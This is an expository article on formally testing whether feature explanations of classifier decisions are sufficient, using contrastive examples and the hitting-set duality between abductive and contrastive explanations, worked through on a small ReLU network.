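# Testing whether a feature explanation is sufficient for a classifier's decision, using contrastive examples and hitting sets

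## Feature explanations, sufficiency and contrastive examples

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns one of several classes. For a loan application, the features might be the income, credit score and requested amount, and the classes "good loan" and "bad loan". Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, whose arithmetic is too complex to follow by eye. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore written programs, called explainers, that report which features account for a given decision. This list of features is called a feature explanation.

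People tend to assume that the features in such a list guarantee the decision. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a set of 400 boosted decision trees on data from the Lending Club website, and for one prediction their explainer returned the rule that a FICO credit score of 649 or less means "bad loan". A loan officer who sees that rule will probably conclude that the applicant's income and the size of the loan make no difference. That conclusion is correct only if the explanation is sufficient, meaning that no combination of values for the other features would change the decision.

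The explainers that come up most often are LIME, SHAP and Anchors. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), generates altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies nearest the original. The linear model gives each feature a weight. In the paper's flu diagnosis example, sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also gives each feature a number, which is the change in the classifier's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Exact computation is slow, so users generally estimate this number from samples. Anchors returns an if-then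 rule, like the credit-score rule above, instead of scores. A rule qualifies if sampling indicates that the classifier keeps the same class on a high enough share of the inputs that satisfy the rule (95% in the paper's examples).

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that all three are still standard tools and that all three are heuristic. A single sampled input that agrees with an explanation but changes the decision proves the explanation insufficient, whereas proving it sufficient by sampling alone would require every input that agrees with it. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 inputs, and the 5,000 samples that Ribeiro and colleagues used when they timed LIME would cover less than half of one percent of them. The results also depend on the distribution chosen for sampling. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive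 Feature Attribution*, list that choice among five that fix what a feature score means, and they argue that no scoring method is free of such assumptions. If the chosen distribution rarely produces the inputs that change the decision, the explainer will rarely find them. This criticism applies most strongly to Anchors, because its rules are supposed to be (nearly) sufficient. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) make the criticism explicitly in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, and most of the heuristic explanations in their experiments were not sufficient.

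### Definitions

To settle whether an explanation is sufficient takes exact terms. The notation here is close to that of Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*.

A classification problem has $m$ features, indexed by $F = \{1, \dots, m\}$. Feature $i$ takes values from a domain $D_i$, and the feature space $\mathbb{F} = D_1 \times \dots \times D_m$ contains every combination of values. A **classifier** is a function $\kappa : \mathbb{F} \to K$, where $K$ is the set of classes. It must not be constant, since a constant classifier leaves nothing to explain. The **instance** is the input $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ whose class $c = \kappa(v)$ needs explaining.

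A set of features $S \subseteq F$ is a **sufficient set** if every input that agrees with $v$ on $S$ gets class $c$:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

The features outside $S$ may take any values in their domains, and they may all change together. (Some authors permit only small changes around $v$, which makes sufficiency easier to achieve.)

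A **contrastive example** is an input that the classifier puts in some other class, that is, an $x \in \mathbb{F}$ with $\kappa(x) \neq c$. Its **changed set** contains the features on which it differs from the instance:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\, i \in F : x_i \neq v_i \,\}$$

In combinatorics, a **hitting set** for a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of sets is a set $H$ that shares at least one element with each of them, so that $H \cap C \neq \emptyset$ for every $C \in \mathcal{C}$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient exactly when it hits the set of features changed in each contrastive example, because a contrastive example that changes nothing in $S$ agrees with the input $v$ on all of $S$ and still gets another class. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used hitting sets to search for small sufficient sets in neural networks.

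The literature uses "contrastive example" in two senses. In *ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), it means an input that is similar to the original but has a different predicted outcome. In *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022), it means a set of features whose alteration can flip the decision. The difference matters because many contrastive inputs can change the same set of features. With real-valued features, for example, there may be infinitely many inputs that differ from $v$ only on features 2 and 3. From here on, "contrastive example" means the input.

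### A network small enough to check by hand

Take three features, each of which is 0 or 1, and the score

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + x_3 - 0.5$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common building block of neural networks. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier returns class 1 if $s(x)$ is above 0 and class 0 otherwise. It is a neural network with one hidden unit and a direct connection from the third input to the output. The instance $v = (1,1,1)$ scores $1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so it belongs to class 1.

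There are only eight inputs.

| Input $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | Score $s$ | Class | Changed set, if contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | {1,2,3} |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | {1,3} |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | {2,3} |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | |

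The hidden unit outputs 1 only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. On these inputs, the network therefore predicts class 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or $x_3$ is 1. The three inputs in class 0 are the contrastive examples.

Suppose an explainer returns {1}, meaning that the first feature having the value 1 is sufficient for the decision. The input (1,0,0) keeps that value and changes the other two, and its class is 0. The explanation fails because {1} has no element in common with {2,3}, the set of changed features.

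The explanation {3} does better because feature 3 is in all three sets, {1,2,3}, {1,3} and {2,3}, so it hits each of them. This matches the formula. With $x_3 = 1$ the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.5$, which is at least 0.5 because ReLU is never negative. The explanation {1,2} also passes, but it needs both features to hit all three sets. Feature 1 hits {1,3}, feature 2 hits {2,3}, and either one hits {1,2,3}. With $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the score is $x_3 + 0.5$, which is positive for both values of $x_3$.

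Changing features one at a time would not show which ones matter for this instance. The inputs (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) are all in class 1, so no single change flips the decision, and someone who tried only single changes might conclude that none of the features matters. Two features have to change together to flip the decision, which is why the definition of a sufficient set lets all the unnamed features vary at once.

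### Sufficient, minimal and minimum

Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. The full set {1,2,3} is sufficient for any classifier and any instance, because the only input that agrees with $v$ on every feature is $v$ itself, but it explains nothing. People therefore look for small sufficient sets, and "small" has two meanings. A sufficient set is **minimal** if removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is **minimum** if no other sufficient set has fewer features. With three features, there are eight possible explanations to sort.

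| Explanation | Changed sets it misses | Sufficient | Minimal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | {1,2,3}, {1,3}, {2,3} | no | | |
| {1} | {2,3} | no | | |
| {2} | {1,3} | no | | |
| {3} | none | yes | yes | yes |
| {1,2} | none | yes | yes | no |
| {1,3} | none | yes | no | no |
| {2,3} | none | yes | no | no |
| {1,2,3} | none | yes | no | no |

The set {1,2} is minimal because neither feature is sufficient alone. If only feature 1 is fixed, the input (1,0,0) changes the decision, and if only feature 2 is fixed, (0,1,0) does. The set is not minimum, since {3} is also sufficient and has one element. The set {1,3} is sufficient and the same size as {1,2}, but it is not minimal, because {3} is sufficient without feature 1. Bassan and Katz find the same pattern for a different three-input ReLU network at the same instance, with {1,2} minimal and {3} minimum.

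To check that a sufficient set is minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own. If a smaller subset were sufficient, it would stay sufficient as features were added back, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to check. At least one of the single removals would therefore have left a sufficient set. This test cannot show that a set is minimum, because the smallest sufficient set may share no features with it, as {3} shares none with {1,2}. Refaeli and colleagues note that most formal work settles for minimal sets because minimum ones are harder to compute.

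A minimal sufficient set is an **abductive explanation** (AXp), though here too the names vary. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use "abductive explanation" only for minimal sets, give "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as synonyms, and call any other sufficient set a "weak" abductive explanation. Bassan and Katz use "abductive explanation" for any sufficient set and the prime implicant label for minimum ones.

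Changed sets also have a minimal version, called a **contrastive explanation**, or CXp. A CXp is a set of features whose change can flip the decision, where no smaller subset can do so. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) pairs abductive explanations, which answer "why this class?", with CXps, which answer "why not another?". For the instance (1,1,1), the CXps are {1,3} and {2,3}. The changed set {1,2,3} is not a CXp because it contains both of them. It also adds nothing to the test, since any explanation that hits {1,3} also hits {1,2,3}.

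All of this depends on the instance. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva use the same logical rule as their example but explain the input (1,0,0), which is in class 0. Its only abductive explanation is {2,3}, and its contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}, because setting either feature to 1 changes the class to 1. Feature 3 alone was sufficient for the decision at (1,1,1), but at (1,0,0) it is sufficient only together with feature 2.

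### Scores and rules on the same network

The network is small enough to compute SHAP values exactly. Let the eight inputs be equally likely and take the score $s$ as the output. The expected score is 0.25 before any feature is known. Learning that $x_3 = 1$ always raises it by 0.5, so feature 3 gets 0.5. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises it by 0.25 if $x_2$ is unknown and by 0.5 if $x_2 = 1$ is already known. These two cases are equally common among the possible orders of learning the features, so feature 1 gets their average, 0.375. Feature 2 gets the same by symmetry. The three values and the starting 0.25 add up to the instance's score of 1.5, as they should.

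Feature 3 has the largest SHAP value, which seems right, but this does not establish that {3} is sufficient. A second classifier has the score $t(x) = 0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2 + x_3 - 1$ and the same rule, class 1 if the score is above 0. It has the same expected score (0.25), the same score at (1,1,1) (1.5), and the same SHAP values (0.375, 0.375 and 0.5). But the input (0,0,1) has $t = 0$, so it falls in class 0 and {3} is not sufficient for this classifier. Two classifiers can therefore have identical SHAP values at an instance and different sufficient sets.

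The mismatch can be much worse than that. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples where the only relevant feature has an exact SHAP score of 0 while irrelevant features have nonzero scores. Marques-Silva attributes this to the quantity that SHAP averages, not to the averaging, and reports work on replacing that quantity with one built from sufficient sets.

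Anchors comes closer to testing sufficiency, because it looks for a set of conditions that keeps the class fixed. But it only requires the class to stay the same in a high proportion of samples, and that proportion depends on the sampling distribution. With all values equally likely, fixing $x_1 = 1$ leaves four inputs, three of them in class 1, so the rule "$x_1 = 1$" has a precision of 75%, well below the 95% threshold. If the sampling distribution instead sets features 2 and 3 to 0 with probability 0.2 each, independently, the flipping input (1,0,0) appears in only 4% of draws, so the precision rises to 96% and the rule meets the threshold. (The Anchors search favors the most precise candidate and would probably return "$x_3 = 1$" here, but "$x_1 = 1$" still satisfies the definition of an anchor.) The classifier has not changed, and {1} is still not sufficient. A user who tested the rule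 on fifty draws from that distribution would have about a 13% chance of never seeing (1,0,0).

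## Why a sufficient set is one that hits every contrastive example

The hitting test rests on one observation about agreement. An input $x$ agrees with the instance $v$ on a set of features $S$ exactly when $S$ contains none of the features on which the two differ:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \iff S \cap \Delta(x) = \emptyset$$

A sufficient set $S$ must hit the changed set of every contrastive example. If $S$ missed one, that example would agree with $v$ on all of $S$ and still get another class, so $S$ would not be sufficient.

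For the other direction, suppose that $S$ is not sufficient. Then the definition fails for at least one input, which means that some $x$ agrees with $v$ on $S$ and has $\kappa(x) \neq c$. This $x$ is a contrastive example. Because it agrees with $v$ on $S$, its changed set has no element in $S$, so $S$ misses it. Putting the two directions together:

$$S \text{ is sufficient} \iff S \cap \Delta(x) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathbb{F} \text{ with } \kappa(x) \neq c$$

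This equivalence follows almost directly from the definition, but it turns a question about inputs into a question about sets of features. With $m$ features, there are at most $2^m - 1$ different sets of changed features, no matter how many contrastive examples exist.

The proof also makes no assumption about how $\kappa$ works, so it holds for a neural network, a decision tree or a lookup table. If only some changes are permitted, the proof still holds when $\mathbb{F}$ is replaced by the set of permitted inputs. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes the same relation for automata, which accept or reject strings of characters. In that setting, the features are the positions in the string.

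### Minimal changed sets are enough

In the three-feature network, the changed set {1,2,3} added nothing to the test because it contains {1,3}. For any classifier, every changed set contains a minimal one because the number of features is finite. An explanation that hits all the minimal changed sets therefore hits all the others too.

The minimal changed sets are the contrastive explanations (CXps). If changing a set of features $Y$ can flip the decision, then some contrastive example $x$ keeps the instance's values everywhere outside $Y$, so $\Delta(x) \subseteq Y$. The sets that can flip the decision are therefore the changed sets and their supersets, and the minimal ones are the minimal changed sets. Equivalently, as Refaeli and colleagues put it, changing $Y$ can flip the decision exactly when the remaining features, $F \setminus Y$, are not sufficient. In the network, changing features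 2 and 3 can flip the decision because {1} is not sufficient.

A CXp needs only one input that flips the decision, as Ignatiev and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper. If feature 2 were an income with thousands of possible values, {2} would be a CXp even if just one of those values flipped the decision. This is the right standard for testing sufficiency, because a single exception makes a set of features insufficient.

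### The duality in both directions

The sufficient sets are the hitting sets of the CXps, so the AXps, which are the minimal sufficient sets, are the minimal hitting sets. The network's CXps are {1,3} and {2,3}, and feature 3 hits both. A hitting set without feature 3 must contain feature 1 to hit {1,3} and feature 2 to hit {2,3}. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {3} and {1,2}, the same two AXps found by checking all eight explanations.

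Conversely, the sets of features that can flip the decision are exactly the hitting sets of the AXps, and the minimal ones are the CXps. To see this, let $Y$ be a set that hits every AXp. Then $F \setminus Y$ contains no whole AXp. Every sufficient set contains one, because we can remove features until removing any more would make the set insufficient. So $F \setminus Y$ is not sufficient, and changing the features in $Y$ can flip the decision. Each step is reversible, so the converse also holds. In the network, a set that hits both {3} and {1,2} needs feature 3 and at least one of features 1 and 2, so the minimal hitting sets are again {1,3} and {2,3}.

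Write $\mathbb{A}$ for the collection of AXps, $\mathbb{C}$ for the collection of CXps and $\mathrm{MHS}$ for the operation that returns all minimal hitting sets. The full duality is then

$$\mathbb{A} = \mathrm{MHS}(\mathbb{C}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{C} = \mathrm{MHS}(\mathbb{A})$$

By the distributive law of Boolean algebra, "fix 1 or 3, and fix 2 or 3" is equivalent to "fix 3, or fix both 1 and 2".

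*Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) states that each element of a minimal hitting set is the only one that hits some set in the collection. Otherwise the element could be removed, and the hitting set would not be minimal. An AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, so each of its features is the only one in it that hits some CXp. Hence a feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) also draws this consequence from the duality.

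### From faulty circuits to classifiers

The duality is older than explainable AI and comes from the diagnosis of broken devices. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) asked how to work out which components are faulty from a description of the device and an observation of what it did. One of his examples is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three bits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1, but the faulty circuit outputs 1 and 0.

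Reiter defines a conflict set as a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. The adder has two minimal conflict sets. The exclusive-or gates X1 and X2 together determine the sum bit, so at least one of them is faulty. The gates X1, A2 and O1 together force the carry bit to be 1, so at least one of those is faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observation, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. The adder's diagnoses are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

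Reiter also noted that the minimal conflict sets are enough, by the same argument as for changed sets. For the adder this cuts ten sets down to two. (Reiter's paper gives the total as twelve, but eight sets contain {X1, X2}, four contain {X1, A2, O1} and two contain both, so twelve counts two sets twice.)

Researchers in constraint solving study the same structure in lists of constraints that cannot all hold, rather than in circuits. A **minimal unsatisfiable subset** (MUS) is a set of these constraints that contradict each other, but removing any one of them makes the rest of the set consistent. A **minimal correction subset** (MCS) is a minimal set of constraints whose removal makes the rest of the list consistent. The MUSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes, and vice versa. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) credits this result to Reiter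 and to Liffiton and Sakallah, whose *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* (2008) gives a procedure for finding every MUS.

A classifier's decision fits this scheme with one compulsory constraint, that the class is not $c$, and one removable constraint $x_i = v_i$ for each feature. These constraints cannot all hold, because the only input with all of the instance's values is the instance itself, and its class is $c$. For the network, the compulsory constraint is $s(x) \le 0$ and the removable ones are $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$. The constraint $x_3 = 1$ alone contradicts the compulsory one, and so does the pair $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$. These are the MUSes, and they match the AXps. Removing $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$ resolves the contradiction, because (0,1,0) satisfies the remaining constraints. Removing $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$ also resolves it, because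 (1,0,0) satisfies those that remain. These two removed sets are the MCSes, and they match the CXps.

| Field | Minimal set that forces a contradiction | Minimal set whose release removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagnosis | minimal conflict set | diagnosis |
| Constraint solving | MUS | MCS |
| Explaining a classifier | AXp | CXp |

In the table, an AXp corresponds to a minimal conflict set, although one might expect an explanation of a decision to correspond to a diagnosis. In a 2022 overview, Marques-Silva explains the mapping, which treats a feature as a working component if it keeps its value, and concedes that the mapping can seem somewhat artificial.

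Ignatiev and colleagues published the duality for classifiers in 2020. Their proof takes a few lines. They show that abductive explanations (AXps) are minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes) and contrastive explanations (CXps) are minimal correction subsets (MCSes), then cite Reiter. With this result, algorithms for finding MUSes and MCSes could be applied to classifiers with minor changes. According to the paper, this made possible the first algorithm for listing AXps one after another.

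### The 2019 duality for global explanations

This result is easy to confuse with a duality that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019) for explanations that do not depend on an instance. Their "absolute" explanation is a minimal list of feature values that forces a given class on every input with those values. Their "counterexample" is a minimal list that forces a different class, so it is not a single input like a contrastive example.

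Two such lists "break" each other if they give some feature different values. The theorem is that every explanation breaks every counterexample. If an explanation did not break some counterexample, one input could have all the values in both lists, and the classifier would have to put it in two classes at once.

For class 0, the network has two absolute explanations, $\{x_1 = 0, x_3 = 0\}$ and $\{x_2 = 0, x_3 = 0\}$. The counterexamples are $\{x_3 = 1\}$ and $\{x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1\}$, and each clashes with both explanations. For the class 0 instance (1,0,0), the CXps are {2} and {3}. The counterexample $\{x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1\}$ has two values, but the CXp {2} has only one feature because this instance already has $x_1 = 1$. The counterexample gives no value for feature 3, and filling it in from the instance produces (1,1,0), which differs from the instance only on feature 2. The 2019 paper uses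 the same filling step to turn counterexamples into adversarial examples, which are the inputs closest to the instance among those the classifier puts in another class.

Counterexamples and CXps also differ logically, because a counterexample guarantees another class for every input that matches it, while a CXp requires only that at least one input change the class. Marques-Silva insists on this distinction in the 2026 overview. The 2020 duality is the relevant one for testing an explanation of a single decision, because the test concerns changes to that instance.

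### An incomplete collection can refute but not certify

A tester rarely has every contrastive example. Missing the changed set of even one known example **refutes** an explanation, whatever examples the tester finds later. An explanation that hits every known changed set remains undecided, because an example nobody has found might still refute it. To **certify** it, the tester needs to prove that no flipping input agrees with it.

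Suppose a search of the network has found only (0,1,0), with changed set {1,3}. The explanation {1} hits this set, so it passes the test. But {1} is not sufficient, because (1,0,0) leaves feature 1 unchanged and still changes the decision. The number of insufficient explanations that pass depends on which examples the search has found.

| Examples found | Changed sets to hit | Explanations that pass | Of these, not sufficient |
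|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | all eight | empty set, {1}, {2} |
| (0,0,0) | {1,2,3} | all except the empty set | {1}, {2} |
| (0,1,0) | {1,3} | {1}, {3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} | {1} |
| (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) | {1,3}, {2,3} | {3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} | none |

In the last row, every explanation that passes is sufficient, but a tester with only those two examples could not know this, because the examples also fit a second classifier for which {1,2} passes but is not sufficient. This classifier differs from the network only in putting (1,1,0) in class 0. Both examples are still contrastive, and {1,2} still hits their changed sets, but it misses {3}, the changed set of (1,1,0).

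An experiment from the 2019 paper shows how random search can miss a counterexample. Ignatiev and colleagues took a neural network that distinguishes handwritten fives from sixes and an image of a five in black and white pixels. They let a patch of 20 pixels vary and kept the rest fixed. They found 20 explanations, each of which sets a single patch pixel to black, and exactly one counterexample, which sets all 20 to white. So only one of the 1,048,576 ways to color the patch changes the decision. A tester who drew 5,000 colorings uniformly at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. A tester who missed it would accept the empty explanation, according to which the patch makes no difference.

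In principle, a tester could certify explanations by finding every CXp, since any set of features that hits them all is sufficient, but there may be far too many to find. A classifier that changes its decision whenever at least ten of its twenty yes-or-no features change has 184,756 CXps, one for every choice of ten features. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that the number of explanations and counterexamples can be exponential in the worst case, though they add that in some settings this rarely happens in practice. Even with every CXp in hand, a tester would need proof that none were missing.

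Algorithms based on the duality therefore include a separate check. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) describes one such algorithm, DAA, which computes a minimal hitting set of the MCSes found so far and then tests whether the constraints in it contradict each other. The algorithm has found a MUS only if they do. Reiter's procedure has the same two parts. In one run on the full adder, it calls a theorem prover five times. Two calls return conflict sets, and the other three each confirm one of the three diagnoses.

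### Why collect examples if one query settles the matter

Collecting contrastive examples is mostly unnecessary for one explanation of one decision. A verifier is a program that searches a region of inputs and returns a flipping input, a proof that none exists, or no answer. If the verifier finishes, a single query decides whether $S$ is sufficient by checking whether any permitted input agrees with $v$ on $S$ and falls outside class $c$. Certifying that $S$ is sufficient requires such a query even if the examples have been collected.

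Contrastive examples become more useful when there are many explanations to test, because checking whether two sets share an element takes almost no time, while a verifier may have to search an enormous space. Reiter designed his procedure to reuse conflict sets it had already found for a similar reason: each new call to a theorem prover could require a very large amount of computation. If a contrastive example changes $k$ of the $m$ features, it refutes every explanation drawn from the other $m - k$, whether that explanation came from LIME, SHAP or Anchors. This rules out $2^{m-k}$ of the $2^m$ possible explanations. With 20 features, an example that changes three of them refutes 131,072 explanations.

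Examples with few changes are the most useful, because each additional changed feature halves the number of explanations that an example can refute. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) connect such examples to robustness in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, the published version of their duality paper. One measure of a classifier's robustness at an instance is the smallest number of features that must change to flip its decision. The features changed by an input that reaches this minimum form a smallest contrastive explanation (CXp).

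The same inputs can be contrastive examples for other instances. The input (1,0,0) is in class 0, so it is a contrastive example for every instance in class 1, provided that the permitted changes include it. Only its changed set needs recomputing, and for the instance (0,1,1) that set is {1,2,3}.

A contrastive example also shows the user why an explanation failed. A user told only that {1} is not sufficient can't tell which omission caused the failure, but the input (1,0,0) shows that setting features 2 and 3 to 0 together flips the decision. Verifiers can return such an input when an explanation fails, so a tester can collect examples without extra queries. The tester can then check later explanations against the saved inputs before calling the verifier again.

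The missed set also narrows the possible repairs. Every sufficient set must include feature 2 or feature 3 to hit {2,3}, so a repair of {1} that keeps feature 1 must add at least one of them. In this network, adding either one is enough. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that, for neural networks, finding contrastive examples and computing a smallest hitting set for them is often more efficient than computing a minimum explanation directly.

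## Choosing the features and the changes that count

In the three-feature network, the features and their possible values are obvious. With a photograph or a film review, someone has to choose both before any search begins. The first choice is the unit of explanation, which might be a pixel, a patch of pixels, a word or a concept such as "harbor". The second is the set of permitted changes, meaning the values that features outside the explanation may take. The same explanation of the same decision can pass the sufficiency test under one pair of choices and fail it under another.

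### Pixels, groups of pixels, words and concepts

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An explanation that lists hundreds of pixels is hard to read and slow to compute. Bassan and Katz therefore divide the image into "bundles", groups of pixels that do not overlap and together cover the whole image. A bundle explanation is a set of bundles for which fixing the pixels inside them keeps the class the same, whatever values the other pixels take. The fixed pixels form a sufficient set in the ordinary sense, so grouping never causes an insufficient set to be counted as sufficient.

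Grouping can hide a smaller sufficient set, though. Suppose the three-feature network has the bundles {1,3} and {2}. Fixing feature 2 alone is not enough, because (0,1,0) flips the decision, so the only minimal bundle explanation is {1,3}. It includes feature 1 only because that feature shares a bundle with feature 3. With the bundles {1,2} and {3}, each bundle is sufficient alone, and the grouping doesn't hide a smaller sufficient set.

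Bassan and Katz compared bundles with single pixels on two small networks, one trained on MNIST and the other on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They used the 100 images from each collection that the network was least confident about, and allowed an hour per image.

| | MNIST, bundles | MNIST, pixels | Fashion-MNIST, bundles | Fashion-MNIST, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within an hour | 100% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
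| Average time (seconds) | 115.3 | 3,264.5 | 119.6 | 140.8 |
| Average bound on size, as a multiple of the smallest pixel explanation | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.23 |

Bundles made a large difference on MNIST and very little on Fashion-MNIST. The last row is the size of the explanation divided by a lower bound on the smallest possible size. This bound is weaker for bundles because a bundle that can flip the decision by itself counts as only one pixel. So some of the rise from 1.61 to 5.13 may come from the weaker bound and not from larger explanations. Bassan and Katz also found the bundle explanations easier to understand, but they judged this by looking at sample images.

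The obvious unit in text is the word. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) explains neural networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. These networks receive each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has five numbers in the paper's experiments. Fixing a word therefore fixes all five numbers together.

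Concepts are further removed from the input. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) splits an image classifier into two parts. The first turns the image into a vector, and the second turns the vector into a class. Each concept is a direction in the space of these vectors, found with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The only permitted change is to erase concepts from the vector before the second part runs. A set of concepts is sufficient if the class stays the same no matter which of the other concepts are erased. For some correctly classified images of ships, "harbor" alone was sufficient, and for some images of deer, "forest" was.

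A vocabulary of 300 concepts allows $2^{300}$ choices of what to erase. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming monotonicity, which means that putting an erased concept back never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, it is enough to erase everything outside the set once and check whether the class stays the same. The three-feature network satisfies the assumption if erasing a feature means setting it to 0, because its score never falls when a feature's value rises. Testing the single input (0,0,1) therefore shows that {3} is sufficient.

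A classifier might return class 1 when two concepts are both present or both absent. If an image contains both, erasing both leaves the class unchanged, so the single run would certify the empty set as sufficient, even though erasing just one concept changes the decision. Canizales and colleagues report empirical evidence that their models are close enough to monotonic. This evidence is not a proof, so these explanations are weaker than a verifier's certificate.

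Erasure is also imprecise, since removing one concept can alter the strength of others. One of the three erasure methods they tested, SPLiCE, rebuilds the vector from a short list of concepts, which can change the vector even when nothing is erased. On the image classifier VGG19, this often changed the prediction. In those cases, keeping every concept did not preserve the class, although the full set of features is always sufficient under the ordinary definition. They dropped SPLiCE for that model.

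Some of the explanations are strange. When CLIP was the classifier, one of the five explanations that applied to the most ship images was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" each appeared in the top five explanations. Canizales and colleagues interpret such cases as the model relying on irrelevant concepts. They may be right, but the direction labeled "sausage" may instead respond to something else that ships and sausages have in common. They suggest that the mapping between VGG19's vectors and CLIP's may also be why VGG19's explanations looked less plausible. Pixel features don't raise this doubt about what each feature represents, although they are harder to interpret.

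### Fewer permitted changes make an easier test

Let $P$ be the set of permitted inputs, which always includes the instance $v$. A set of features is sufficient relative to $P$ if it meets the earlier definition with $P$ in place of $\mathbb{F}$. If $P$ is contained in a larger set $Q$, an explanation that is sufficient relative to $Q$ is also sufficient relative to $P$, because every input in $P$ is also in $Q$. For the same reason, a flipping input in $P$ refutes an explanation relative to both sets. An explanation that is sufficient relative to $P$ may still fail relative to $Q$, because there may be a flipping input in $Q$ that is outside $P$.

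The strictest choice is to allow every input in the feature space, $P = \mathbb{F}$. A common alternative is to allow only inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the instance. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines distance-restricted explanations this way, with $P = \{x \in \mathbb{F} : \lVert x - v \rVert_p \le \epsilon\}$, where $p$ selects the distance measure. The hitting-set duality holds for this choice, as it does for any set of permitted inputs.

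We can try this on the network by letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and letting every feature outside the explanation move by at most $\epsilon$. At the instance (1,1,1), those features range from $1-\epsilon$ to 1. The score is lowest when they all drop to $1-\epsilon$, so we only need to check that input.

- With nothing fixed, the lowest score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2\epsilon) + 0.5 - \epsilon$. For $\epsilon$ up to 0.5 this equals $1.5 - 3\epsilon$, which reaches 0 at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The empty set is sufficient below that radius.
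- With feature 1 fixed, the lowest score is $(1-\epsilon) + (1-\epsilon) - 0.5 = 1.5 - 2\epsilon$, so {1} is sufficient for $\epsilon$ below 0.75. The same holds for {2}.
- With feature 3 fixed, the score is at least 0.5, so {3} is always sufficient.
- With features 1 and 2 fixed, the lowest score is $1.5 - \epsilon$, which is also at least 0.5.

| Radius $\epsilon$ | CXps | AXps |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | empty set |
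| from 0.5 to just below 0.75 | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| from 0.75 to 1 | {1,3}, {2,3} | {3}, {1,2} |

The explanation {1} is minimal at a radius of 0.6 and insufficient at 0.8. It is longer than necessary at 0.4, where the explanation can be empty because no change that small affects the decision.

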